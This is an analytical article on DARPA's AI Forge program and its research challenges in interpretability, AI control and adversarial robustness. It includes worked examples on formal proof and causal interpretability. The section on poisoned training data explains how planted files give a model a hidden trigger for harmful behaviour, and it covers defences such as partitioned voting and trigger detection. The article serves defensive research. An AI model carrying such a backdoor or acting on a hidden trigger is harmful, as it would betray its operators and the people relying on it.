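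The office looks for gaps in what AI can do. "We're not trying to build new foundation models," Mergen said, referring to the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI and Google sell. Winchell described DARPA's role similarly that same month. The agency's AI budget is far too small for it to compete with the frontier companies.

One gap is power consumption. Lincoln wants to go beyond transformers running on graphics chips to "the next algorithm and perhaps the algorithm after that", which could run on a handheld device instead of in a giant server room. This would be especially useful to the military because a drone can't reach a data center when an enemy is jamming its radio. Lincoln didn't say how much he wants to cut power use. A thousandfold cut, for example, would bring a 10-kilowatt server down to 10 watts, which a small battery can supply.

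### Misalignment and mathematical proof

On June 22, 2026, the office published DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), a solicitation that is open for a year. The office wants "trustworthy, understandable AI" that soldiers can use wherever they are, and it wants to "mitigate risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests".

So DARPA officially regards misalignment as a problem worth funding research on, but it gives the subject one sentence, without defining the term or suggesting an approach. *AI Forge*, DARPA's research agenda for a university program announced that same month, uses the word more narrowly, for an AI agent whose learned goals differ from what its operator intends. The difference matters in a military setting because a weapon that does exactly what its operator wants is aligned in this narrower sense, regardless of how it affects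 everyone else's interests.

The office is much more definite about how to make software reliable. It prefers formal methods, the mathematical proof techniques Winchell described at GEOINT.

Suppose a ship's computer must never turn the rudder more than 35 degrees either way. A short program seems to guarantee this by using 35 if the requested angle is above 35, −35 if it is below −35, and the requested angle otherwise. Testing can't establish that this always works, because computers usually store such an angle in 64 bits, which allow about 18 quintillion combinations. Trying a billion of them every second would take nearly 600 years. A proof covers them all at once by showing that each of the program's three branches gives a result between −35 and 35.

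In this case the proof fails because the program has a bug. Computers use a value called "not a number" for the result of a meaningless calculation, such as zero divided by zero. This value is neither above 35 nor below −35, so the program would send it to the rudder unchanged. Ordinary tests could easily miss this, but proof-checking software would reject the program until someone added a line to handle it.

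DARPA says that formal methods, used judiciously, can remove "virtually all exploitable vulnerabilities" in software. But someone must first state mathematically what the software should do, which is easy for a rudder limit and much harder for image recognition. Nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a fishing boat, so nobody can prove that an AI model will never mistake one for a warship. The solicitation's passage on formal methods is about software in general, and Winchell's wish to verify the behavior of AI models this way is far more ambitious.

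### AI Forge

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which told DARPA to lead a program on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. The plan named the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, as partners. Winchell had been director for two months. The resulting program, AI Forge, is therefore weak evidence of his own priorities, although he has been in charge while DARPA worked out the details.

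CAISI is now called CAISSI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*. The center's duties include testing whether commercial systems pose risks in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

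DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. They agreed on 15 research challenges, five in each area. DARPA published the challenges on June 1 and plans to revise them every six months.

The interpretability challenges are about making the behavior and decisions of AI systems understandable to people. DARPA wants researchers to find the causes of a model's behavior, and to trace failures that appear only after a long series of interactions, without seeing inside the model. It also wants automated explanations that are true as well as fluent, ways to understand why an AI agent took a series of actions, and ways to judge scientific work by AI whose knowledge exceeds that of the experts.

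AI control is about making sure that AI systems reliably do what people intend and that people can correct them.

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended under deliberate attack. The attacker may have tampered with the training data, may be another AI that probes for weaknesses thousands of times a second, or may have taken over one member of a group of cooperating agents. DARPA also wants to protect systems that keep learning while in use, since an enemy could feed them bad data for months. Finally, it wants to measure robustness well enough that officials can rely on the results when deciding whether to deploy a system.

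In *Frontier AI for National Security*, a talk from August, program manager Matthew Marge (2026) argued that "the market will not solve this organically" because commercial AI is built for speed and usefulness. This is only partly convincing, since hospitals and banks also want AI they can understand and trust, and several frontier companies already do interpretability research. The argument is stronger for problems that few paying customers have, such as keeping a group of AI agents working after an enemy has taken over some of them.

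### Money and rules

In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, DARPA said it expected to make several awards a year for projects costing $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. The first round limited each project to $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website. That limit excludes computing, which teams request separately. DARPA does not appear to have published a total budget. Ten projects at the limit would cost $15 million, or about 6 percent of what DARPA requested for AI research in 2026.

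Universities join a forum and may each submit one abstract per round, on one challenge. A governing council, led by DARPA with NSF as co-leader, invites some teams to a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, negotiates the contracts. The winning teams demonstrate their results to the council after 12 months, and DARPA wants them to release their work under open-source licenses.

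These rules make the program simple to run, but they probably exclude some good ideas. MIT and Carnegie Mellon have many AI research groups, yet each university gets only one entry, like every other member. Lead researchers must also be US citizens or permanent residents, though much of the field's talent comes from abroad.

### Finding out why a model gave an answer

The first interpretability challenge addresses a weakness in many current methods, which show that something inside a model correlates with a decision but not that it causes it. Suppose a model sorts pictures of trucks into military and civilian, and researchers find an internal signal for mud that is strong whenever the answer is "military". The model may be relying on the mud, or it may be judging by the shape of the truck, and military trucks happen to be muddier.

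Researchers can find out by suppressing the signal while leaving the rest of the model alone. If the answer switches to "civilian", the signal helped cause the decision, and the model is likely to make mistakes about clean army trucks. But large models often have several parts that can do the same job. When researchers suppress one, another may take over, so the answer stays the same and they wrongly conclude that the mud didn't matter.

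DARPA wants operators, and not just specialists, to be able to predict how such mechanisms will behave under stress. To succeed, a team would have to correctly predict when a model will fail under conditions the team hadn't studied, including for very large models whose internal logic may shift during use. DARPA doesn't say how accurate the predictions should be, which is surprising because it asks every new program what measurements would disprove its idea.

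### Training on data that an enemy may have altered

The first robustness challenge is poisoned training data. An attacker plants files that train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase or image appears, and then do something harmful. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee that all the data is clean when a model learns from much of the internet.

Adding more good data doesn't help either. DARPA says that a small number of bad files can be enough for an attack, and that this number stays constant as the dataset grows. If 500 files were enough, they would make up 0.05 percent of a million files but only 0.00005 percent of a billion.

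DARPA therefore asks for models that stay safe even if some of the data is bad. One approach is to prove a limit on how much harm a given number of bad files can do. For example, researchers can divide the data among 101 small models and let them vote on each answer. Ten bad files can corrupt at most ten of the models, so if the winning answer is more than 20 votes ahead, those files can't have changed the result. But each model learns from only about 1 percent of the data and will be much less capable than a model trained on all of it. A solution would have to give a similar guarantee without losing so much ability, at a cost a frontier company would accept.

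The agency also suggests tests that detect the effects of a hidden trigger when nobody can find the files that created it. Testers have to provoke the bad behavior without knowing the phrase that sets it off. If they find nothing, the model may have no trigger, or they may not have tried the right phrase.

### Progress by autumn 2026

In August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. After the renaming order of September 29, the website's home page, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, listed a fourth area, AI assurance, and nine challenges for a second round.

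One of the two AI assurance challenges, checking scientific results from AI that exceeds human expertise, was under interpretability in June. The other is maintaining the case for trusting a system as conditions change, which makes sense because a model update can make a test result out of date. DARPA revised its questions before any first-round team could have finished its 12 months, so it had no answers to the first set. The organizers do not appear to have announced who won funding in the first round.

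### What is new about the program

DARPA was working on reliable AI well before Winchell arrived. Its AI Next campaign, which began in 2018, included research on explaining and assuring AI. AI Forward, which followed with workshops in 2023, focused on trustworthiness, according to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*. DARPA also solicited proposals for SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) before he became director. SABER tests battlefield AI by attacking it, while AI Forge funds more basic research into why such attacks work and how to build systems that withstand them.

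AI Forge pursues mostly old aims in a new way. University teams get short, fairly small awards and access to computing and models they could not otherwise afford. Frontier companies helped choose the research questions and have an advisory board. Their involvement should keep the research relevant to the models people use, but it also gives them some influence over how the government will judge their products. DARPA presents this influence as an attraction, telling companies they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI. It would be safer if people with no stake in the companies' sales had the final say on the tests.

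### Whether reliability speeds up adoption

DARPA hypothesizes in its program announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), that this research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. This is plausible where an official has to certify a system before anyone may use it, because a careful official will say no or ask for more tests without good evidence that the system works.

But the military can adopt much of its AI without such evidence. Many Pentagon staff started using the commercial models on GenAI.mil before AI Forge had funded any research. Good tests can also slow adoption, and they should when they show that a system is unsafe. If DARPA judged the program only by how much AI the military adopts, it would count a well-founded decision to reject a system as a failure.

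The greater worry is that the research will come too late. DefenseScoop reported in May that DARPA is also trying to speed up the operational use of AI, and Emil Michael has made applied AI the first of his six technology areas. Before the Action Plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* warned that slow bureaucracy could leave federal work on AI assurance and security "perpetually behind the curve".

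The timetable so far supports that warning. DARPA published a list of challenges more than ten months after the White House's instruction, and projects that take their full 12 months won't deliver final results before the second half of 2027. According to Marge's own slides, new models now appear more than once a year. By the time a team demonstrates its method, the military may well be using a newer model, so the method will be of little use unless it works on models the team never studied.
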